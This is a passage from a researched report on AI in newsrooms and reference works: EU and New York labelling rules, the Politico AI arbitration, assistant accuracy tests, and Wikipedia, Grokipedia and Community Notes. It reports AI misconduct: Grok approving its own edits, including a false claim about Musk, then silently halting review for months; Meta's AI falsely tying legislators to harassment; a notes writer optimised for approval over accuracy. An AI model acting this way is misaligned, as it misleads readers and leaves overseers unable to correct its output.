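The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpreted "public interest" broadly and the exception for reviewed text narrowly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the final version, from July 20, requires a substantive rather than cursory review. The exception also lapses if AI makes a material change after the editor has signed off. If an editor approves an AI-written report that a hospital will close temporarily, and an AI program then drops the word "temporarily" when shortening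 it for the newspaper's app, the publisher would have to review the short version or label it.

On June 10, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that offers a way to show compliance. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards.

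This concession is sensible for a newspaper where a second person already reads every story. It is riskier where editors only glance at the headline, because a written policy can describe a thorough review that nobody has time to do. Suppose a regional website uses AI to turn the records of 40 council meetings into 40 stories a night. An editor who spends 15 minutes checking each story against the record needs ten hours. Spending one minute on each takes only 40 minutes but is hardly a review, so to comply honestly the website would have to label most of the stories.

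The exception covers only text. An AI-made image, recording or video that could pass as authentic counts as a deep fake, and the publisher must disclose it even if an editor approved it. The European Commission (2026) gives the example of a newspaper podcast that clones the voices of its regular presenters to discuss the news. The podcast would need a label even if an editor checked every word of the script, because the cloned voices would mislead listeners. A cartoon version of a historical picture would not need a label.

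### The Politico arbitration

In the United States, the clearest test of a limit on AI in a newsroom came from an employment contract. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News belong to a union called the PEN Guild, which ratified its first contract with the company in 2024. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes the two clauses that mattered:

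- Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs.
- Any AI that it uses in newsgathering must meet its own ethical standards and have human oversight.

The union first filed grievances in August 2024. Management did not resolve them, and an arbitrator heard the dispute on July 11, 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). The dispute concerned two products. "Live Summaries" produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and Politico put it near the top of its homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico journalists.

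On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products. Politico had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain, and no human had edited the output. The summaries contained factual errors and broke Politico's style rules, and nobody corrected them. The reports misrepresented some of their sources and contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". He concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", which he identified as accuracy and reliability. These details come from the union, which had an interest in presenting the ruling as a victory, but its quotations leave little doubt about the result.

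Politico's contract requires notice and human oversight however accurate the tool is, so an unsupervised report builder would have broken it even without making errors. A better model would have helped with the complaint about ethical standards but would not have prevented this breach, although the word "yet" could suggest otherwise.

The citations in the subscriber reports were also a problem, because the reports relied on reporters' bylines for credibility although the reporters had not seen what the software produced from their work. Readers take a byline to mean that the reporter stands behind the article, so if a report misstated an article's content, the subscriber might reasonably have blamed the journalist it cited.

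After months of negotiation over the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The company has not given up AI. It could presumably introduce another tool if it gave notice, bargained and assigned someone to supervise the output.

The contract is stricter than Article 50(4). In Europe, Politico could have published both products unreviewed as long as it labelled them, whereas the contract required human oversight. But only the union could enforce the clause, and a subscriber who relied on a faulty report had no rights under it.

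### New York's FAIR News Act

A law could protect readers of every news organisation, including those without a union. New York's legislature came close to passing a strict one. Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the FAIR News Act in July 2025. The original bill, *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025), required a label on content that AI had substantially created. A human worker with the authority to approve, reject or change this content had to review it before publication. Employers had to tell their staff how they used AI, and could not use it to replace workers or cut their hours.

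Of the requirements in earlier versions of New York's FAIR News Act, only labelling remained in the version that both houses passed in June 2026. It requires a conspicuous notice on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. Under the New York State Senate text, the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop violations without proving that they injured anyone, and the court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

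The bill also has a large exemption for content eligible for copyright registration, which needs no label. In the United States, a work generated entirely by AI is not eligible because it has no human author, but using AI as an aid does not disqualify a work. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association expects the practical effect to be minimal, since nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible.

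Copyright is a poor test of editorial responsibility because it depends on whether a person contributed creative expression, and an editor can check a draft carefully without adding any. The table compares three ways of handling an AI draft about a matter of public interest.

| How the newsroom handles the draft | EU, Article 50(4) | New York, original bill | New York, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
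| Publishes it unread | Label | May not publish | Label |
| An editor checks every fact and changes almost nothing | No label | Label | Label |
| A reporter rewrites it thoroughly but checks no facts | Probably a label | Probably no label, but someone with authority must review it | Probably no label |

If the aim is to warn readers about unreliable text, the bill as passed treats the second and third cases the wrong way round. It requires a label on the editor's story, which has been through a serious check, but not on the reporter's, which may repeat the model's mistakes in better prose. The EU rule handles both more sensibly because it depends on the review.

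Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, which would take effect 60 days after she signed it. She had not yet decided on November 4, when NYPIRG urged her to approve it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). On November 20 she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that the platforms' answers might be inaccurate. According to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she objected that the bill covered every generative system regardless of context, including artistic content, and might run into constitutional problems. The FAIR News Act is much narrower, but it regulates the press, which has especially strong constitutional protection. The veto therefore makes her approval of the act look less likely but does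 not rule it out.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, sets out the case against the bill along these lines:

1. A compulsory label forces a news organisation to publish a message that the government chose.
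2. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the choice of what goes into a newspaper is an exercise of editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects.
3. Courts would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law that restricts speech no more than necessary.
4. The bill would struggle to pass, and its vague wording raises a separate problem of due process.

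Supporters can answer that New York already requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press replies that advertising has less protection than editorial content. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Rottman adds that singling out one technology for a label makes newsrooms take a side in a public controversy. This claim goes too far, because a notice that AI wrote most of a story is a statement of fact that editors could publish whatever their view of AI. The objection to compulsion does not depend on the claim, however, because American courts can also be suspicious of laws that compel factual statements.

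The objection to enforcement is more persuasive. To find out whether AI "substantially" created a story, the attorney general would have to investigate how reporters produced it, and the bill provides for subpoenas to do so. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, points out that nobody knows whether the word covers research or polishing grammar. An official with a grudge against a newspaper could use that uncertainty to demand its drafts and messages, even if the copyright exemption meant the story needed no label. The exemption therefore removes much of the benefit to readers but still leaves newsrooms open to investigation.

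The broadcasters also object that a station could unfairly be held liable for an accurate story, or for one it took from a national news service without knowing that AI had written it. A legislature could fix this by penalising only publishers that knew, and by giving investigations to an independent body.

Europe has no exact equivalent of this constitutional barrier, but Article 50(4) raises the same practical worry. A regulator who doubts that a review was substantive has to ask who read the story and what they checked. Because the code leaves existing editorial procedures in place, it reduces this intrusion but also makes a sham review harder to discover.

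### What newsrooms keep and lose

All these rules assume that an organisation that takes responsibility for a text also controls it. The 2026 review by Sorrentino and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because newsrooms keep the responsibility and the formal right to decide what to publish while some of the judgment shifts to language models.

The review also finds that authority moves from newsrooms to the technology companies that supply the models and the platforms that distribute the news. Most newsrooms buy their AI from these companies. Managers usually decide whether to adopt it, and journalists seldom have much say in its design. Suppose a supplier updates a model and its summaries of court cases start to leave out the defence's arguments. No editor chose that change, and a small newsroom may have neither the staff to notice it nor the bargaining power to get it reversed. The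 newspaper would still be answerable to its readers for the summaries, and it might also have to respond to the defendant's lawyers.

Sorrentino and colleagues examine whether newsrooms could keep or regain authority by involving journalists in designing and introducing AI. They conclude that this can shift real power but can also be a token exercise. The Politico contract is a good example of a real shift, since the company had to bargain with its journalists and lost when it didn't. A staff committee that management could ignore could not have forced the company to withdraw the two products.

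The review cannot show how often any of this happens. It covers publications from 1955 to 2025, including theory and practitioners' accounts as well as experiments. Sorrentino and colleagues kept studies that dealt with at least one way editorial authority moves, and left out work that considered only how well the models perform. Their selection will therefore contain many descriptions of authority moving and few of newsrooms where an editor uses AI every day and remains in charge. This makes the review more useful for explaining how editors could lose control than for establishing that most of them have.

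### AI answers about the news

Many people now get news from AI assistants, which may draw on a newspaper's reporting but have no editor to approve each answer. In December 2024, the BBC gave four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists reviewed the answers and found significant problems in 51%. The assistants introduced factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, and 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

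The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a much larger test, which they published in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact.

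| Result of the EBU and BBC test | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problems with sourcing | 31% |
| Major problems with accuracy | 20% |

Sourcing was the most common problem counted in the headline figure of 45%. An answer can be correct while crediting the wrong outlet or none, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. Poor sourcing still matters for accountability, because a reader who cannot trace a claim does not know whom to ask for a correction. The broadcasters published their criteria, but they were not neutral judges because they compete with AI companies for audiences.

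The results are also old, because the assistants answered the questions in May and June 2025 and the leading models have improved a great deal since then. The figures are good evidence that people were getting unreliable news from AI in 2025, but they are a poor guide to how often today's assistants make mistakes.

Even an accurate assistant would leave a gap in responsibility. If a newspaper's report is right and the assistant's summary of it is wrong, the newspaper cannot correct the summary and may not know it exists. Article 50(4) probably does not help, because it concerns published text and an assistant usually answers one person in private. The bill that Hochul vetoed would have covered such answers, but only by requiring a warning. Meta's AI had falsely linked two of the bill's sponsors and other New York legislators to sexual harassment allegations in 2024.

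### The publishers' case

One of publishers' two main arguments against outside rules on how they use AI is that it lets them report things they would otherwise ignore. The Associated Press, for example, began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014 and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. That software only put figures into prepared sentences. A language model can extend coverage to council minutes or planning applications, but it can also invent a councillor's remark, so the extra coverage needs more checking than the earnings reports did.

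This is a strong argument against requiring someone to review every story. The website covering 40 council meetings a night could not have published most of its stories under New York's original bill. If the alternative is no report, residents may be better off with an unreviewed one that they know to treat with caution. The argument is much weaker against Article 50(4), which allows unreviewed stories if they are labelled. A publisher who objects even to the label presumably expects readers to trust the story less once they know how it was produced, which is a reason to tell them.

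The other argument is that publishers should make their own editing decisions. Purnell, of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that news organisations depend on readers' trust and so have a stronger incentive to use AI responsibly than any law could give them. Large newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* have written their own rules, which they can revise as the technology changes. Readers seem to want such rules. In a 2025 Trusting News survey, more than 60% of respondents said news organisations should use AI only if they have clear ethical guidelines.

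The weakness of this argument is that a publisher can ignore its own guidelines. Jon Schleuss, the president of the NewsGuild, makes this point in support of the FAIR News Act, and Politico is an example. It had ethical standards, a stylebook and a reputation to protect, but on one of the busiest political nights of the year it put unedited AI text on its homepage and left the errors there. It changed its behaviour because of a contract that somebody else could enforce.

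Contracts also avoid most of the constitutional problem, because the publisher agrees to the limit and no official has to inspect the newsroom. Rottman, who opposes the FAIR News Act, suggests that lawmakers focus on keeping the state from interfering with collective bargaining. That would help journalists at large organisations such as Politico. It would do little for a local website with two employees and no union, where publishing AI text offers the greatest benefit but staff have the least time to read it first.

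## Encyclopedias and public fact-checks: who decides what is published

Volunteers decide what appears on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on the social network X. Neither has a publisher who answers for everything they publish, as a newspaper does. Wikipedia bans AI from writing articles, while Community Notes lets AI write notes but not decide which ones appear. At Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched in October 2025, an AI model writes articles and decides what is published, including which corrections to accept.

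### Wikipedia: a ban on AI-written articles

On March 20, 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. ACS, the Australian computing society, reports that the vote was 40 to 2. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists the exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate a whole article from another language's Wikipedia.

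An editor who has written a paragraph about a bridge can therefore let a model fix the grammar. If the model also adds that the bridge opened in 1911, and the editor keeps the date, the editor has broken the rule even if it is right.

The policy's stated reason is that AI text often violates Wikipedia's core content rules, which require neutral articles based on published sources that other people can check. That reason will weaken as models improve. The other reason is workload. Reports about AI text had been overwhelming the editors who deal with them (404 Media quotes a complaint about this). Someone can generate a plausible article in a minute, while a volunteer may need an hour to look up its sources. Better models would not remove this problem, because someone still has to check an article to know that it is accurate.

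Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated article content came in stages. In the first half of 2025, staff at Wiki Education, which trains new editors, found more and more signs of AI in trainees' work, such as oddly placed bold words and bulleted lists. Their review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, notes that Wikipedia by then prohibited AI images and AI comments in discussions, and had a guideline against generating new articles. Earlier proposals for a broader policy failed because editors, though they agreed that something had to change, found them too vague or too rigid, according to the administrator Chaotic Enby in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). German-language editors had adopted their own comprehensive ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds in favour, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles,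 AI may only assist*.

Almost a million people edit the site each year, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), so forty-two votes are very few. The decision is defensible because editors can propose changing it the same way they adopted it.

Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual debate. An editor might do this for a new article about a medieval abbey that cites three books no library holds. For a less obvious case, the editor can propose deletion and see whether anyone objects, or open a full public discussion. Only an administrator can delete the page. The author can then appeal to that administrator or ask for a review on a public discussion board, for example if the accusation of using AI was wrong. If the AI text is only a paragraph in an existing article, any editor can usually remove it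 without an administrator.

The policy is hard to enforce because it bans a method that readers cannot see. An editor who generates a paragraph, checks every sentence against its source and removes stray bolding will probably never be caught, although that editor has also done most of the work the rule is meant to protect.

### Grokipedia: one model writes and rules on corrections

Grok, xAI's language model, generates Grokipedia's articles, which numbered about 885,000 at launch and over 6 million by August 2026. Readers can't edit the articles, but they can suggest corrections through a form. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion and makes the approved changes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the median suggestion got a decision in roughly three minutes in the early months.

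Grok also suggests edits, which it then reviews itself. CJR reported in February 2026, using data collected by Columbia University's Tow Center, that more than three-quarters of suggestions now came from Grok. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. A model reviewing its own suggestion may repeat any error that led to it. On January 31, for instance, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned Musk, though the batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

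Grok stopped reviewing suggested edits in the spring of 2026. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They submitted an easy one, that SpaceX had gone public in June, and got no decision. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found none that Grok had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. To check whether Grok was still changing articles without public notice, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and the company had not told contributors anything.

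The public record of past decisions had become unreliable too. Each suggestion refers to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite in March seems to have broken those links. Many accepted suggestions then appeared in the log as rejected. In the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits were listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

Grok was rechecking articles and handling readers' suggestions again by September 30, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). For about five months, though, a person with a false claim in their entry could not get it corrected on the site. The claim could also have spread, because other AI systems use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of roughly 356,000 such citations, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

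### Grokipedia's sources and errors

The largest study of Grokipedia's sources covers the launch version. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, and compared them with Wikipedia articles of the same title. They split each article into short overlapping passages and used a model to score how similar the passages were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the 56% of articles that carried Wikipedia's licence averaged 0.90 and the rest averaged 0.77.

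They then graded the citations using a list of 880 websites whose reliability Wikipedia's editors have often discussed.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

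The last row exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources and so has more chances to include a bad one. A supporter of Musk could also object that the grades come from the editors whose judgment Grokipedia is supposed to replace. Triedman and Mantzarlis addressed this by repeating the test with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from expert ratings. Wikipedia still did better, though by a smaller margin, with 27.4% of its citations going to the better-rated sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes figures from Mantzarlis for controversial topics, on which nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles used a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's.

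A newer study suggests that the differences have persisted beyond the launch version. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), updated in October 2026, uses 1,000 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics and sorts nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source. Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and on publications by think tanks and campaigning organisations.

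Triedman and Mantzarlis had found the opposite for academic sources, with 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and two among Wikipedia's. The studies are hard to compare because one counted popular websites across the whole encyclopedia and the other classified each cited work in a much smaller set of articles, almost a year later. Neither tested whether the articles were true, and the type of source alone can't show this, because a think tank can be right and a journal article may not support the sentence that cites it.

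*LLMpedia* (2026) compared the accuracy of Grokipedia with that of LLMpedia, an AI-written encyclopedia the researchers had built themselves. A language model extracted single factual claims from articles, and the researchers checked them against Wikipedia and the wider web. Grokipedia's share of true claims was 6.9 percentage points lower than LLMpedia's when the claims were checked against Wikipedia, and 2.9 points lower when they were checked against the web. Its share of false claims was more than twice LLMpedia's. The smaller gap is probably the fairer measure, since Grokipedia is partly intended to disagree with Wikipedia. The researchers were also testing a rival to their own system, and their comparison doesn't show how either encyclopedia compares with one written by people.

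The most detailed check of a single entry comes from its subject. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 errors, or one every 175 words, in an article of about 5,600 words that was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Only seven were inventions. A separate entry merged Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with a baseball coach of the same name. Wikipedia's article on Adair has 700 words and no errors. One entry is a tiny sample, but few outsiders could have checked it so thoroughly. Adair still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, which is good at finding obscure details and can add balance. For example, the Wikipedia article contains no criticism of Adair's work, and Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules prevent Adair from adding any.

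### Community Notes: AI may write, but people rate

Anyone who signs up as a contributor to Community Notes on X can propose a note that adds context to a misleading post. Other contributors rate the note, and a scoring program uses their ratings to determine whether everyone on X sees it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, with only people rating them. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025.

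The program does not simply count votes, because the larger political side would then win. It looks for notes that people like even though they usually disagree. The published model predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

```
predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term
                   + (rater factor × note factor)
```

The baseline is the general level of ratings across all notes. The rater term is higher for people who tend to rate everything as helpful. The two factors represent viewpoint, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program infers these factors from which people have agreed with each other in the past, without any labels for who is on which side. It chooses all the values so that its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. The note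 term is what remains of a note's popularity after the program has allowed for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X shows the note if this term passes a threshold.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The baseline is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and the threshold is 0.4. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 of them "helpful".

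| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 45 of 50 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts ratings of 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from people on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from people on the right, which match their actual ratings. Most of the note's support comes from its viewpoint, so its note term stays low and would remain low even if another thousand left-leaning people liked it. For Note B, viewpoint explains none of the support, so the whole difference between the baseline of 0.3 and the average rating of 0.9 goes into the note term.

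The real program is more complicated. For example, it penalises notes with few ratings, and a note effectively needs at least 10 before X will show it, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

The threshold measures agreement rather than truth, so a correct note on a divisive subject may never appear, while a mistaken note that both sides find plausible can. Published notes seem to be mostly right, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, but the study was done before AI systems wrote any notes.

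### How AI-written notes have done

An AI writer has to qualify before contributors see its notes. X checks 50 trial notes for working links, abusive language and whether they address the post without giving an opinion. After that, the number of notes the writer may submit depends on its hit rate. X calculates this by taking the number of notes that raters found helpful enough to show, subtracting the number they judged unhelpful, and dividing by all the writer's recent notes, excluding undecided ones with fewer than 10 ratings. A writer with 100 such notes, of which 12 were shown and 2 judged unhelpful, has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. With 22 shown and 2 unhelpful, the rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500.

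The most productive AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, which is based on Grok. Miller and colleagues, who work for the company, measured its output from June 2 to 29, 2026.

| Community Writer's share of the total | |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown | 52% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

By these figures, one AI writer now produces more than half of the notes that X shows, but takes up less than a quarter of the raters' effort.

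An independent field test was less favourable. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X and found that 13.07% of its notes reached the status needed for display, compared with 18.02% of human notes. However, raters judged about 1% of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with about 4% of human notes. The AI tended to submit its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which the program penalises. The comparison may therefore understate the quality of the AI's notes.

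The same AI did worse than the human average but had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. This is presumably because a few skilled people write a large share of the successful human notes, while most writers have little success.

None of these results measures accuracy, because a note succeeds when raters approve it. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful before, so it has learned to write notes that raters like. Whether those notes are accurate or merely convincing depends on whether raters check the sources. Requiring approval from both sides makes it harder for a note to succeed by flattering one of them, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that nobody checks.

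### Who can reopen a decision, and who answers for it

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | People | Grok | People and AI |
| Who decides what appears | Editors | Grok | Human raters, through a scoring program |
| How to reopen a decision | Edit the page, discuss it or appeal a deletion | Ask Grok again | Add ratings or propose another note |
| What the public can inspect | Every change and most of the arguments | A log of suggestions, with errors | The ratings and the program's code |

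If any source can be wrong, Grokipedia has the worst arrangement of the three, because readers who dispute Grok's decision can appeal only to Grok. The company can overrule the model, but readers have no right to make it do so. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but readers would still have nowhere else to appeal. Wikipedia's editors also make mistakes, but someone who disagrees with one editor can take the argument to others.

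Grokipedia is more accountable than Wikipedia in one respect, because it has an identifiable owner that a person could sue. Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms and risk little more than their accounts. But accountability also includes explaining and correcting decisions. Wikipedia's editors do both in public every day, while xAI did not tell contributors that nobody was reading their suggestions.

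No individual can explain why a note appeared on Community Notes, because the decision came from many ratings and a calculation. But outsiders can repeat the calculation because X publishes the code and data. Repeating it is a little like checking a formal proof, though it confirms only that the program handled the ratings correctly, not that the note is true. Publishing the code and data is especially important because SpaceXAI runs the scoring program, sets the quotas and operates the largest writer. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer gets no special access and must meet the same quotas as other AI writers.

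### When AI notes outnumber the raters

AI can write as many notes as X allows, but the people who rate them are volunteers with limited time. Suppose they supply 10,000 ratings a day, enough to give 1,000 notes the minimum of 10 each. If AI writers raise the number of proposed notes to 5,000 and the ratings are spread evenly, each note gets two and X can't show any of them. People would still have the sole power to approve notes but couldn't use it. Raters are already stretched, since 54% of undecided notes have fewer than 10 ratings.

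The quotas are meant to prevent such a flood, and the Community Writer also discards most of its drafts. In June, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from X's largest list of candidate posts but submitted notes on only 8,981. X showed notes on 946. Another program checks the ratings of submitted notes every minute and deletes those that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

This saves the raters a lot of time, but it also leaves most of the decisions against publishing to software. People can veto any AI note that reaches them, but they never see the ones the AI threw away. The damage is limited as long as people keep writing their own notes. In June, 30% of posts with a shown note had no AI proposal, so human writers were still finding things the AI had missed or rejected.

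It is less clear whether people will keep writing notes. On 42% of posts with a shown note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need for another, and they describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. But their figures leave room for doubt. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. For every 100 notes shown at the start, all written by people, 186 were shown a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, it wrote about 97 of these, which leaves at most 89 for people, a fall of at least 11%. Its share may have changed since June, and people might have written less for other reasons, but X should publish the number of human notes over time so that others can check.

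The quotas also limit how many notes each AI writer can submit, not their combined total. Only 19 outside and in-house accounts were active in the period Miller and colleagues describe, but if a hundred good AI writers joined, each could earn the right to submit 500 notes a day. X could prevent this by capping the total number of AI notes based on how many ratings people supplied the week before.

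## Whether the responsible person really checks

Most of the limits described so far rely on a person to read an AI system's output and take responsibility for it. A scientist approves the research agent's paper, an editor reviews an AI-written story so that it needs no label, and a Quebec judge compares an AI summary with the transcript. If these people sign without checking, as the arbitrator in Quebec did with the authorities his AI tool had added, the limit is much weaker than it seems.

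### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Many of the algorithms make predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The documents take three approaches.

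| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Why Green thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No decision "solely" by automated means | 20 | Almost any token human involvement satisfies it |
| Human discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People tend to reject good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and explaining the algorithm can make people trust its errors more |

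Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Green traces the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called "an impossible task". An institution adopts a system because it outperforms people, then asks the same people to catch its mistakes.

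Green's second objection is that oversight rules make a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

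The first objection is strongest for predictions, because a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Much of the checking in courts, journals and newsrooms is easier. An editor, for example, can check whether a quotation appears in its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research showing that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Green's evidence also predates the spread of language models, so newer experiments are a better guide to the cases in this report.

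### Experiments with reviewers

In Los Angeles, a company that has bought someone's debt can ask for a default judgment if the debtor does not respond to its lawsuit. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen requirements, although the average file has 55 pages. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI assistant that recommends an answer on each requirement and shows the passage in the file that supports it. They had 66 law students review 12 real cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

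The students who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than the unaided students. They caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 without the assistant. They also noticed most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few where unaided students got the answer right. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests that their review improved accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

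The students had up to ten minutes a case and a checklist, so they probably did better than hurried staff would. Worledge and colleagues also looked at 92 requests that the court had already decided. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Weak checking is therefore not unique to AI, and it would be unfair to compare AI-assisted review with a perfect human reviewer.

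A newsroom experiment had a less encouraging result. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they made 26 short news videos, mostly with a tool that used GPT-4 to write scripts. Their editor found 15 problems serious enough to require refilming a whole video, and 19 minor ones. Eleven of the serious problems and 15 of the minor ones came from the AI, and the students had accepted all of these and spoken the lines on camera. When asked why they had kept awkward phrases, they typically replied, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists also accepted poor suggestions.

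Most of the problems concerned tone, length or wording, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often journalists would miss a false fact. It also counts only the problems the editor noticed. But it suggests that a newsroom should not rely on the person who worked with the AI to check the result. The editor was seeing each video for the first time and noticed faults that its maker had missed or stopped noticing.

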